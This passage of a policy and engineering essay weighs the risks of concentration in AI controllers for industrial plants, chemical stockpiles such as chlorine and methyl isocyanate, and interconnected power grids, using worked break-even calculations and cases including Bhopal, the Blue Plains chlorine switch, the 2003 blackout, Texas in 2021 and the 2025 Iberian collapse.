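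In practice, a heatwave raises demand in many areas at once. If demand in every pair of areas has a correlation of ρ, the shared reserve must be √((1 + (N−1)ρ)/N) times the total of the N areas' separate reserves. For sixteen areas, this is 40 per cent of the total at ρ = 0.1 and 59 per cent at ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0.3 it never falls below about 55 per cent, however many areas join.

Better AI forecasts could reduce the errors and so the reserves needed, but sixteen areas that all buy the same forecasting model will tend to be wrong on the same days. If that raised ρ from 0.1 to 0.3, the shared reserve would have to grow by almost half, unless the errors shrank by about a third.

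Sharing reserves requires power lines and an agreement about who helps whom, but not a single controller. It is therefore a weaker argument for centralised AI control than it may appear.

### The fixed cost of a controller

An AI controller's cost depends much less on how much equipment it runs than a plant's cost depends on its size. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of copies. A plant's cost grows with size to the power 0.6, but for a controller the exponent may be close to zero. In that case, N separately developed controllers cost N times as much as one. Let F be the yearly cost of developing, validating and staffing one controller.

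The Yokkaichi column gives an idea of what F covers. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the project began in August 2020, seventeen months before the AI first ran the column by itself. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers reviewed the controller's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain what it did or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the ordinary control system.

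All this was to control two valves. During the first 35 days of autonomous control, nervous operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The team put a more stable version into service that April, and the plant's staff kept refining it. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about a large grid operator in the eastern United States, also treats sustaining AI over the long term as a separate task. Because this work continues, F is a yearly cost rather than a single payment.

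Five companies that each develop such a controller pay F five times. They would pay much less if they all bought one supplier's product, because the supplier would repeat only the work specific to each plant. Suppliers are moving in this direction. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37 per cent of the data-centre vendors surveyed already offered AI features and another 25 per cent planned to. But a shared product raises β, the common-cause share, so five copies of one controller may give little protection.

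### Pooled data and coordination

A single controller may also perform better because it learns from more data. When Google's cooling system first took direct control, efficiency was 12 per cent better than before. Nine months later the improvement was about 30 per cent, and the training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to the extra data. If they are right, five controllers that each collected a fifth of the data would need nearly four years to improve as much.

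Their figures are inconclusive because the system also went through its first winter in those months and learned to use the cold weather, and a separate controller would have had the same winter. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. In any case, separate owners can pool their data and keep separate controllers, although training on the same data may give the controllers similar faults.

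One controller can also coordinate equipment that would work against itself under separate controllers. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) notes that conditions at different points in a data centre depend on one another. This is a reason to give each building a single controller, but not to share one controller across all of a company's buildings.

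The case for a wider view is stronger for equipment on the same grid. Suppose each of the thousand garage batteries needs an hour's charging at 5 kilowatts, and electricity is cheap for five hours a night. If every battery starts when the price drops, they draw 5 megawatts in the first hour. A central controller could charge 200 batteries in each hour and keep the peak at 1 megawatt. But if each battery picked one of the five hours at random, the busiest hour would have about 216 batteries on average, and the peak would be 1.08 megawatts. In this example, random choice gives nearly all the benefit of central control.

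Central control can achieve more in other problems. In a standard example from traffic theory, one road always takes an hour, and another takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. If each driver chooses the quicker road, they all end up on the second one and take an hour. A planner who sent half of them along each road would cut the average to 45 minutes, so choosing separately makes the average trip a third longer. Mathematicians have proved that the increase is never larger than this in a road network where delays rise linearly with traffic, but it can be much larger where they rise more steeply.

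These comparisons are idealised, and operators have published few based on measurements. Donnellan and colleagues say that companies experienced in using specialised AI in data centres are slow to share their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

### The break-even point

Suppose one controller fails badly with probability p each year, and such a failure costs L. With N separate controllers that are each as likely to fail, the expected loss falls from p·L to p·L·[(1−β)·N^(1−a) + β], by the same reasoning as for tanks or power plants. The yearly saving is therefore

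p·L·(1−β)·(1−N^(1−a)),

and the extra controllers cost (N−1)·F. Splitting pays if the saving is larger than that cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 0.02, L = $5 billion and a = 1.5. One controller then has an expected loss of $100 million a year. At β = 0.3, using five controllers reduces that loss by about $38.7 million but requires four extra payments of F, so splitting pays if F is below about $9.7 million. At β = 0.8, the reduction is only $11.1 million, and F must be below about $2.8 million.

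| Number of controllers | Yearly saving at β = 0.3 | Highest F at which splitting pays | Yearly saving at β = 0.8 | Highest F at which splitting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20.5m | $20.5m | $5.9m | $5.9m |
| 3 | $29.6m | $14.8m | $8.5m | $4.2m |
| 5 | $38.7m | $9.7m | $11.1m | $2.8m |
| 10 | $47.9m | $5.3m | $13.7m | $1.5m |

The first split brings the largest gain. If F is $9 million and β is 0.3, three controllers are better than one by $11.6 million a year, but five are better by only $2.7 million. At β = 0.8, no number of controllers can save more than $20 million, which is less than two controllers save at β = 0.3.

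The formula leaves out what a single controller gains from pooled data and coordination. If those gains are worth $20 million a year, the limit on F for five controllers drops from $9.7 million to $4.7 million at β = 0.3, and at β = 0.8 splitting would not pay even if the extra controllers cost nothing.

It also assumes that a small operator's controller is as reliable as a large one's, which High Reliability Theory gives reason to doubt. If each of the five controllers fails with probability 0.03 instead of 0.02, the saving at β = 0.3 falls from $38.7 million to about $8 million. The saving disappears if that probability rises above roughly 0.033. Even at 0.03, splitting would still make the worst case rarer, as it does with plants. The chance of losing everything in a given year would be about 0.9 per cent with five controllers, compared with 2 per cent with the single controller.

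F is the easiest of these quantities to find, because it appears in accounts. The failure probability p is much harder. Control Global reports no model-related problems at Yokkaichi in more than four years, but four years without problems are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly failure probability as high as 53 per cent. The damage exponent a is also uncertain, and lowering it from 1.5 to 1.2 halves the saving from five controllers. At a = 1 there is no saving. β is probably the hardest to measure, because several different controllers would have to do the same job for long enough to fail together.

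A cheaper option than splitting is to keep one AI controller and put independent limits on what it can do at each site. Google's local control systems did this, and so do the alarms and automatic shutdowns at Yokkaichi, where the AI was never the only safety barrier. If local limits stopped three-quarters of the harmful failures, the expected loss would fall by $75 million a year, nearly twice what five controllers save at β = 0.3. Splitting the controller as well would then pay only if F were below about $2.4 million.

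Local limits work best against commands that are dangerous at a single site. Charging at full power is safe for any one garage battery, so a limit in the garage would allow it, but it endangers the grid when a thousand batteries do it in the same minute. Separate controllers or a cap on how much equipment can change at once may be the only protection against failures like this.

### Why operators centralise too much

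The break-even calculation includes the loss to everybody, but a company counts only the part it will have to pay. Suppose that part is a tenth of L, and F is $5 million. At β = 0.3, five controllers would save society $38.7 million a year for an extra $20 million, but would save the company only $3.9 million. The company would spend more than it saved, so it would keep one controller. With these numbers, splitting is worthwhile for society but not for the company whenever F is between about $1 million and $9.7 million.

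A tenth is a plausible assumption, because a company worth $500 million can pay for at most a tenth of a $5 billion disaster, even if a court holds it fully responsible. Responsibility may also be unclear. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission grid operators, has asked the European Commission for clear liability rules for AI tools in control rooms.

Outages at data centres usually cost their operators much less than this. Donnellan and colleagues asked 77 operators that had had a significant outage how much their worst one cost, including lost business and damage to their reputation. Four-fifths put it at $1 million or less. A customer whose business stopped may have lost far more than the operator paid in compensation.

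Companies have some reasons to be careful, such as insurance premiums and the fear of losing customers. A regulated utility may also be able to pass F on to its customers, which would give it less reason to economise on controllers. But even full liability might not be enough if separate companies use the same software. In the illustrative case, the failure of one company's controller costs about $447 million. If all five companies bought the same product and it failed everywhere at once, the damage would be $5 billion, $2.8 billion more than five separate failures would cause. A company that expected to pay for all the damage it could do alone would still leave out that $2.8 billion when choosing a supplier.

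## Chemical plants: smaller stocks, safer substitutes and distance from people

A tank of chlorine is the clearest case of concentrated energy, because it already contains everything needed to do the damage. An operator who opens the wrong valve, or an AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi, can release only what the tank holds. Owners can also measure the stock, unlike a small probability of failure.

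### From the tank to the town

Chlorine boils at −34 °C, so suppliers keep it liquid under pressure. If a tank ruptures on a warm day, about a fifth of the liquid turns to gas at once, and more evaporates from the spray and the pool on the ground. The gas is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so on a still night it spreads along the ground and thins out slowly.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes owners of large stocks work out a worst case. They assume that the largest vessel empties in ten minutes, in a light wind and stable air, and look up how far the gas would travel before it thinned to 3 parts per million. Most people could breathe that for an hour without serious or lasting injury, so the distance shows where injuries might begin, and deaths would happen much closer in. For chlorine in a built-up area, the EPA's tables give roughly these results (the tons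 are American, of 2,000 pounds):

| Largest vessel | Release rate | Worst-case distance | Area within that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ton cylinder | 200 pounds a minute | 1.3 miles | 5 square miles |
| Ninety-ton rail car | 18,000 pounds a minute | 14 miles | 600 square miles |

The rail car holds 90 times as much as the cylinder, but its gas reaches only about 11 times as far, because the distance grows roughly with the square root of the release rate. The area the gas reaches grows with the square of the distance, so it is nearly proportional to the stock. If people are spread evenly across the land, the damage exponent is therefore close to 1, compared with about 0.67 for explosions.

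If each cylinder were as likely to fail as a rail car, dividing the car's load among ninety well-separated cylinders would leave the expected number of people within reach of a release about the same. But the worst single release would cover 5 square miles instead of 600.

The circle overstates how many people one release can reach, because the wind carries the gas in one direction. A cloud that spreads over a 30-degree wedge covers a twelfth of the circle. The same correction applies to Perrow's claim that one ninety-ton tank car could endanger up to seven million people. A circle with a radius of 14 miles contains that many only if more than 11,000 people live on every square mile, as they do around New York. The wedge would contain fewer than 600,000 of them.

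Estimates of deaths are lower still. *Securing Wastewater Facilities* (2007), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites a 2004 White House estimate of the harm if attackers ruptured a chlorine rail car in a city. Up to 17,500 people could die and 100,000 could need hospital treatment. An actual release in Graniteville, South Carolina, in January 2005 was much less deadly. A freight train hit a parked train and released 11,500 gallons of chlorine, most of a tank car's load. The gas killed nine people and injured at least 529, according to *Preventing Chemical Terrorism*, George Hawkins's testimony to Congress as head of Washington's water utility. Graniteville is a small town, which probably explains much of the difference.

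### Bhopal and inherently safer design

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz responded with a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*, arguing that engineers should remove hazards where they can before adding equipment to control them. Engineers now call this inherently safer design. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists four ways to do it: minimise the dangerous substance, substitute a less hazardous one, moderate the conditions, and simplify the process. Blast walls, alarms and checklists, by contrast, leave the hazard in place if they fail.

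At Bhopal, Union Carbide stored methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid that it made and then turned into a pesticide. The tank that leaked in December 1984 held about 40 tonnes. The stock let one part of the plant keep running when another stopped, which Kletz pointed out was convenient but not essential. When water got into the tank and started a reaction, the refrigeration was off, and the scrubber and flare that should have destroyed the gas were out of service or too small. A plant that used the liquid as fast as it made it would have held a few kilograms. Manufacturers could also make the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate.

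The industry was slow to act on this. A plant at Institute, West Virginia, was still storing tonnes of methyl isocyanate in 2008, when an explosion killed two workers and threw debris near one of the tanks. The next year its owner, Bayer, announced an 80 per cent cut in the stock, and in 2011 it gave up the chemical.

Engineers generally start by asking whether the plant can use less hazardous material. Nitroglycerine makers once mixed the explosive in pots that held about a tonne, and later switched to a continuous reactor that held about a kilogram. A plant with a smaller stock need not be smaller itself, so its owner can often keep the savings from building large that the six-tenths rule describes.

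A plant that cannot reduce its stock of a dangerous chemical may be able to use a safer substitute. Many oil refineries make high-octane petrol with hydrogen fluoride, which EPA describes as lethal at 30 parts per million. Others use sulphuric acid, ionic liquids or solid catalysts. Sulphuric acid does not form the same kind of drifting cloud as leaked hydrogen fluoride, but refineries consume far more of it and so need more deliveries. Converting or replacing a hydrogen fluoride unit costs between $50 million and $900 million, according to estimates EPA found, so a substitute that is easy to choose for a new refinery may be very expensive for an existing one.

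Some plants can make a hazardous substance on demand. Others can store it in milder conditions, for example by chilling ammonia until it is liquid at ordinary pressure or by dissolving it in water. A leak then releases gas more slowly, although the refrigeration for chilled ammonia has to keep working.

Distance from homes comes last because it leaves the hazard in place. By the square-root relation, homes five miles away are outside the worst-case distance for chlorine only if the largest vessel holds less than about 12 tons. The land in between also has to stay free of homes, and at Bhopal poor families had settled right up to the plant. In greater Los Angeles in May 2026, a chemical tank that threatened to explode forced 50,000 residents and more than 20 schools to evacuate, according to *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*, an opinion piece in LA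 School Report. A planner can keep homes away from a new plant but can do much less about an existing suburb.

### Replacing chlorine at Blue Plains

The Blue Plains works in Washington treats sewage for more than two million people and used to disinfect it with chlorine gas. On 11 September 2001, six ninety-ton rail cars stood on the site, four miles from the Capitol. Four cars held chlorine and two held sulphur dioxide, which removes leftover chlorine from the water. Crews were unloading one of each. The cars had come through the centre of the city.

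The utility already planned to replace both gases with liquids during its ten-year building programme. After the attacks it had a temporary system running within 60 days, and the rail cars left. By October 2003 it had a permanent system using sodium hypochlorite, a strong bleach. Spilled bleach stays liquid, so staff can contain it. Hawkins put the total cost at $16.4 million and said yearly spending on chemicals rose from about $800,000 to more than $2 million. After the change, 1.7 million people no longer lived within reach of a gas release, and staff needed less training and had fewer accidents.

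Spreading the $16.4 million over twenty years, without interest, and adding the extra $1.2 million a year for chemicals gives a yearly cost of about $2 million, or $1.20 for each person protected. Ridgley's *Water Woes in a Post 9/11 World* reports a lower figure of 25 to 50 cents per customer. If society is willing to pay $10 million to prevent one death, and a release could kill 17,500 people, the switch was worth making as long as the yearly chance of such a release was above about 1 in 90,000. If the worst possible release would kill nine people, as the one at Graniteville did, the chance would have had to be above 1 in 45.

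The same conversion can therefore be good value in a capital city and poor value in a small town. Hawkins told Congress that local communities should keep the choice, and said that 66 per cent of the utilities in an informal survey had already stopped using the gas. But Blue Plains is a poor example of local choice working well. The utility had known about the danger and the remedy for years but converted only after it was frightened, and the conversion then took just two months.

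GAO found that conversion costs for large works in general ranged from about $650,000 to just over $13 million. Of 206 large works that answered an earlier GAO survey, 85 still used chlorine gas, and 20 of those planned to stop. Bleach costs more than chlorine gas, weakens in heat and sunlight, and also leaves hazardous by-products in the water. Ultraviolet light needs no chemicals but may not work in cloudy water, and it uses more electricity.

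### Risk on the road and the railway

A gallon of commercial bleach can replace roughly a pound of chlorine gas, so replacing one ninety-ton rail car takes about 180,000 gallons, or 36 road tankers. If a plant used one rail car a week and its bleach supplier was a 100-mile round trip away, the tankers would drive about 187,000 miles a year. Crashes involving large trucks kill roughly 1.7 people per 100 million truck miles in the United States, so the deliveries would cause about one death every 300 years. Switching to bleach would still save lives on average if the yearly chance of a chlorine release that killed 17,500 people was above 1 in 5.5 million.

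Some managers still take the extra traffic seriously. GAO describes a plant in Maryland that planned to spend $4 million on ultraviolet light, although a plant of similar size in Virginia had converted to bleach for $1.2 million. The Maryland plant chose ultraviolet light partly to keep bleach deliveries off local roads.

The calculation also leaves out the bleach factory. If the factory makes bleach from chlorine that arrives by rail, the tank cars still run, but to a different town. A treatment plant can avoid this by making its own bleach from salt, water and electricity. Washington's utility later commissioned a study of that option for Blue Plains, although its reason was the rising price of bleach, according to *Evaluation of Onsite Sodium Hypochlorite Generation*.

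Perrow's proposal to put less in each shipment can increase the risk if it moves chlorine from rail to road. A road tanker with 20 tons of chlorine has a worst-case distance of about 7 miles, compared with 14 for a rail car, but replacing one rail car takes more than four tankers, and each shares the road with other traffic. *Transport Mode Selection for Toxic Gases* (Bagheri, Verma and Verter, 2014) modelled shipments of chlorine and ammonia along six North American corridors. Rail carried less risk than road in all six, whichever measure of risk was used. These figures are model estimates, since serious releases are too rare to count. They suggest that a plant that reduces its stock by switching from rail cars to road tankers may just be moving its risk to the people along the road.

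Smaller loads that stay on the railway avoid that problem, but they may travel in the same train, so one derailment can rupture several cars, which is a common-cause failure. Perrow's other proposal, to send the trains around big cities, looks better. If the detour is 30 per cent longer but passes a tenth as many people, the expected number exposed falls by 87 per cent, provided the track is as good. In *The Cost and Risk Impacts of Rerouting Railroad Shipments of Hazardous Materials*, Glickman, Erkut and Zschocke (2007) found that some detours reduced risk substantially at a small extra cost, but noted that railways offer fewer alternative routes than roads do. Since 2008 federal rules have required American railways to compare routes for the most dangerous cargoes and use the safest practicable one. Blue Plains no longer needed a route once it stopped using the rail cars.

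### American law in late 2026

The main American law on chemical accidents is EPA's Risk Management Program, which applies to about 11,500 sites, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention*. The program covers a site if it holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine.

In 2024 EPA adopted a rule requiring refineries and chemical manufacturers to study safer technologies. The rule also required 662 sites to put at least one protective measure in place. These were sites within a mile of another such plant, refineries using hydrogen fluoride, and sites that had recently had an accident. The measure could be a blast wall or a combination of alarms and procedures, so even these sites did not have to reduce their stocks of hazardous chemicals.

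The deadline for these duties is 10 May 2027, but most plants may never have to meet it. In February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw the duties for existing plants but to require a study of safer technologies for newly built processes. About 1,500 existing plants would no longer have to do the study, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). EPA had apparently not issued one by early December.

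EPA's main evidence is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023 under the older rules. It adds that 72 per cent of the 662 sites had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. This is decent evidence that ordinary accidents have become rarer, but much weaker evidence about the accidents that smaller stocks are meant to limit, because a site that might have a catastrophe once in a thousand years can be expected to go five or ten years without one.

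The cost comparison has the same weakness, because it uses ten years of accidents that did not include a disaster like Bhopal. EPA puts the cost of the 2024 requirements for the 662 sites at about $209 million a year and the damage from their accidents at about $278 million a year, so the requirements would have to prevent three-quarters of that damage to pay for themselves. But at $10 million a life, preventing an accident that would kill 17,500 people is worth $175 billion. The requirements would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of such an accident, across all 662 sites, by about 0.12 percentage points, a change too small to detect in ten years of accident counts.

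EPA has already faced this difficulty in New Jersey, which has had similar requirements for years. In 2019, EPA concluded that accident rates were no lower in places with such rules. In 2022, it decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion.

EPA also argues that substitution can shift risk, since a new chemical or process may bring hazards that nobody recognised when studying it. Some risk does shift, as the tankers of bleach show. This is a good argument against forcing a particular substitute on every plant, but a weak one against making plants study the alternatives, because an owner would find most of the new hazards through such a study.

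Protection against deliberate attack has weakened more abruptly. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required sites with dangerous chemicals, except water works, to meet security standards and admit inspectors. By 2023 the government had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 sites as high-risk, based mainly on the quantity and concentration of the chemicals they held. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The programme expired in July 2023.

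Owners now decide how much security they need. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the responsible agency can no longer require assessments or collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites. The agency offers voluntary help, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. The expired programme had also checked about 500,000 people for terrorist links. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement for those checks, but the agency did not agree. According to the trade publication 3E, members of both parties and industry associations want the standards back.

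The programme's lapse matters for deconcentration as well as for guards and fences, because it ended an incentive to keep smaller stocks. High-risk status had depended on quantity, so a company could escape the inspections by keeping less.

### European thresholds and stocks split on paper

The European Union's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a toxic release in 1976, sets two quantity thresholds for most of the substances it covers. Sites that hold more than the upper threshold must produce a full safety report, and local authorities must prepare an emergency plan for the surrounding area.

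| Substance | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Ammonia (anhydrous) | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 tonnes |

The tank at Bhopal held more than 250 times the directive's upper threshold for methyl isocyanate. The directive also requires governments to allow for safe distances between hazardous sites and homes when they plan land use. The American programme sets no national minimum distance. GAO cites an official estimate that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site using high-risk chemicals.

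Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, which may do little for safety. A vessel holding 2,400 pounds of chlorine is below the American threshold and one holding 2,600 pounds is above it, but a worst-case release from the larger vessel would endanger people only about 4 per cent farther away.

Companies might also divide a stock on paper, though both systems make the crudest version of this difficult. The European rules add up everything one operator holds at a site, so replacing one 30-tonne tank with two of 15 tonnes doesn't change the total. The American rules count vessels together if they are connected or close enough for one release to involve both. If the vessels are far enough apart to count separately, they are separate failure domains, and the split has reduced the amount that one release can involve.

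Divided ownership is harder to deal with. Two companies on neighbouring plots in Europe could each hold 15 tonnes of chlorine and stay below the upper threshold, although one fire might release all 30 tonnes. The directive requires neighbours to share information if an accident at one site could set off an accident at the other, but it does not add their stocks together. Neither system generally counts rail cars in transit, so a plant can keep its official stock low while full cars wait on a siding down the line.

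Thresholds can also lead to real reductions. Bleach is exempt from the American programme's planning requirements, which gives water works a further reason to switch. In Virginia, the Hampton Roads Sanitation District converted seven of its nine regional plants from chlorine gas to liquid bleach. The title of its account, *Fallout from the Clean Air Act*, attributes the change to the law that created the programme. It is unclear how many companies have made such reductions and how many have only rearranged their stocks. Records from the expired security programme might help show this, but when GAO asked for the data, the agency no longer had them in a form that auditors could readily review.

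## Power grids: interconnection, size and planned separation

A power grid, unlike a chlorine tank, stores hardly any energy, yet one broken line can black out people hundreds of miles away. How much a grid can lose at once depends less on the size of its power stations than on the links between them and how protective equipment reacts to a failure.

### How one failed line overloads the next

Electricity flows along every path between generators and customers, with more of it on the paths that resist it least. When a line fails, the power it carried moves to the other lines almost instantly, even if that overloads them. Suppose three identical lines carry 60 megawatts each and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each. If a second fails, the last line has to carry 180 and soon fails too.

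Operators guard against this with the n−1 criterion, the requirement that no single component's failure may cause a blackout (Brummitt, Hines and colleagues, 2013, *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science*). The three lines meet it at first, but not after one fails, because the remaining two carry 180 megawatts between them and either one alone could carry only 100. The operators then have to reduce the flow to 100 megawatts before anything else fails, usually by starting generators nearer the customers.

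Overloaded lines fail mainly because they get hot. A line carrying 20 per cent more current than its limit produces 44 per cent more heat, and the hot metal expands and sags towards whatever is underneath. Relays, the devices that detect faults and trigger switches to open, can also respond to a heavy current as if it were a short circuit.

Failures can also spread through voltage. Voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power, so it can jump when a large customer suddenly disconnects. Nearby equipment may then disconnect to protect itself, which can raise the voltage further.

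Brummitt and colleagues stress that a failure changes currents and voltages throughout the network, so blackouts do not spread from one neighbour to the next as an epidemic does. They add that hundreds of organisations each run part of a shared grid and none of them knows the state of the whole. Dividing control among many companies therefore has a disadvantage on a grid that it does not have for separate tanks of chlorine.

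### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The final report of a joint US-Canadian task force, published in April 2004, traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. Between 3:05 and 3:41 in the afternoon, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and failed. All three were within their rated limits, and the first was carrying only 44 per cent of its limit. Their load moved to smaller lines, many of which also failed. Just before 4:06, a relay disconnected another large line because the heavy current on it registered as a fault. Within about seven minutes the blackout had reached New York.

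The task force thought that FirstEnergy might have stopped the cascade by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. Its operators did not know they needed to, because their alarm software had stalled at 2:14. The utility had a back-up server, but the two servers were a single failure domain for this defect. When the server running the software failed at 2:41, it passed the stalled program to the back-up, which failed thirteen minutes later.

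According to the task force, FirstEnergy had not understood the weaknesses of its system, noticed that the system was deteriorating, or kept trees away from its lines. The regional coordinators who should have helped lacked working tools and had no joint procedure for problems near the boundary between their areas.

Perrow blamed this poor management on the industry's concentration, in a chapter titled *Disastrous Concentration in the National Power Grid*. FirstEnergy had grown through mergers in 1997 and 2001, and he argued that companies with that much economic and political power could neglect maintenance. The task force did not rule on this, but it recommended an independent study of how restructuring and competition affect reliability.

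Perrow's explanation fits the untrimmed trees fairly well. It fits the alarm failure less well, because a small utility could have bought the same software, and other utilities had. The confusion between coordinators counts against the explanation, because it arose from dividing control of one physical network among several organisations.

### Did concentration cause more outages?

Perrow also held that outages increased as the industry became more concentrated after deregulation, and some figures support him. The engineer Massoud Amin counted 58 American outages that each affected at least 50,000 customers in 1996–2000, up from 41 in the previous five years. If the true rate had not changed, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in eleven. Outages of 100 megawatts or more rose only from 66 to 76, which chance could easily explain.

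A longer record is also inconclusive. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large blackouts in North America*, examined reports from 1984 to 2006 and found that large blackouts had not become rarer, even after allowing for growth in demand and population. That is disappointing after two decades of better technology, but it is not the increase needed to support Perrow's claim.

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, studied American nuclear reactors as many of them passed to a few large companies. Deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance, mostly because reactors shut down less often and for shorter periods. A reactor shutdown rarely blacks out customers, so this does not settle whether the same changes make power lines more reliable, since the owner of a line may gain little from spending more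 on maintenance.

Deregulation, mergers and a large increase in long-distance trading happened at about the same time, and national totals cannot separate their effects. A fair test would compare merged utilities with similar ones that did not merge. Perrow's explanation of Ohio is plausible, but without such a test his claim about the national trend is unproven.

### Is there a best size for a grid?

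Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) analysed fifteen years of North American blackout records and found that large blackouts were far more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average. The sizes roughly followed a power law, like the Pareto distributions that can make diversification increase risk. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) later estimated α at about 1.3 for the number of customers affected, although they could not rule out other heavy-tailed distributions.

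At α = 1.3, a blackout ten times as large is about twenty times as rare. If damage is proportional to the number of customers who lose power, the larger blackouts contribute half as much to the expected loss as the smaller ones. If damage grows with size to the power 1.5, they contribute about 1.6 times as much. A country should worry more about its few enormous outages than its many local ones if the damage exponent is above 1.3. It may well be, since a long regional blackout can stop water, fuel and telephones together.

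To explain the pattern, Carreras, Newman, Dobson and their colleagues built a computer model of a grid that changes over many years. Demand grows a little each day, and lines occasionally fail at random. After a failure, the program recalculates the power flows, overloaded lines may fail, and the program repeats these steps until the cascade stops. Engineers in the model then strengthen the lines involved in the cascade. Growing demand uses up the new capacity, and the grid drifts back to a state in which large cascades are possible.

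Preventing small blackouts may make large ones more likely, as Brummitt and colleagues note. In the model, small blackouts prompt upgrades, and without them the grid can run closer to its limits for longer. Levees can have a similar effect by attracting people to a flood plain.

In *Does Size Matter?* (2014), Carreras, Newman and Dobson used such a model to compare grids of different sizes. In a bigger grid, each area can draw power from more neighbours, but a cascading failure can also spread further. They found what appeared to be an optimal size, where the risk of failure balanced the benefit of being larger. That size depends on the cost of a large blackout, which is difficult to estimate.

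In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) asked how many links there should be between two networks. Their model adds load to randomly chosen points. A point that reaches its limit passes one unit to each of its neighbours, which may push them over their limits. With no links between the networks, each has to absorb all its own cascades. A few links let each network pass some load to the other, which makes large cascades rarer. The chance of a large cascade was lowest when roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the points had a link to the other network. Beyond that, cascades arriving from the other network did more harm than the links prevented. The extra links also added capacity, which let the two networks accumulate more load before a cascade began.

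A simpler calculation shows why an intermediate number of links can be best. Suppose an isolated region would black out from a power shortage in 10 per cent of years. Each link to a neighbour halves that chance but lets a neighbour's collapse spread to the region in 0.5 per cent of years. The yearly chance of a blackout is 10 per cent with no links, about 5.5 per cent with one, 2.6 per cent with four and 3.2 per cent with six. If each link let a collapse spread in 2 per cent of years, the best number of links would fall from four to two.

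The figure of 7 or 8 per cent is not a sound basis for planning a real grid. In the 2012 model, load moves only between neighbours, and a year later Brummitt and colleagues warned that models of power grids built this way offer little insight. Still, the models give reason to doubt that more interconnection is always safer or always more dangerous. They also suggest that when two regions have unequal capacity, the number of links that is best for one may not be best for the other, so letting each owner choose may not produce the best number for everyone.

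### Texas and Iberia

Texas runs its own grid, largely to stay outside federal regulation. In February 2021 a severe cold spell froze power stations, wind turbines and gas wells while demand for heating rose sharply. On 15 February ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered utilities to start cutting off customers, and the cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

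Texas's links with neighbouring grids could bring in only about 1,220 megawatts, 6 per cent of its largest power cut. The Midwestern and Great Plains grids next to Texas also ran short in the same storm, but they could draw nearly 13,000 megawatts from farther east, according to the joint investigation by federal regulators and NERC, the North American grid reliability body. Their largest cuts were about 700 and 2,700 megawatts respectively. In a 2021 study for a renewable energy association, Michael Goggin estimated that each extra 1,000 megawatts of links to the Southeast would have saved Texas nearly $1 billion.

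More links to other grids would not have kept the gas wells from freezing, though. After a similar storm in 2011, investigators had recommended protecting equipment against cold, but many owners had not done so. In El Paso, in the far west of the state, the utility kept power on for nearly all its customers. El Paso is on the western grid, but its utility had also spent money on cold-weather protection after 2011, so its experience does not show which mattered more.

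The Spanish and Portuguese grids had stronger links and still collapsed completely on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the sequence. That morning the voltage in Spain was unsteady, and power was swinging back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings, but their measures reduced the load on the lines, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a group of wind and solar plants near Granada disconnected, removing 355 megawatts. The grid lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 more one second after that.

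Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that raises or lowers voltage without delivering energy. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected. Most renewable plants did not adjust to the voltage, and some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Operators could have connected more of the coils that lower voltage, since only about 58 per cent of the capacity was in use, but staff had to switch them by hand.

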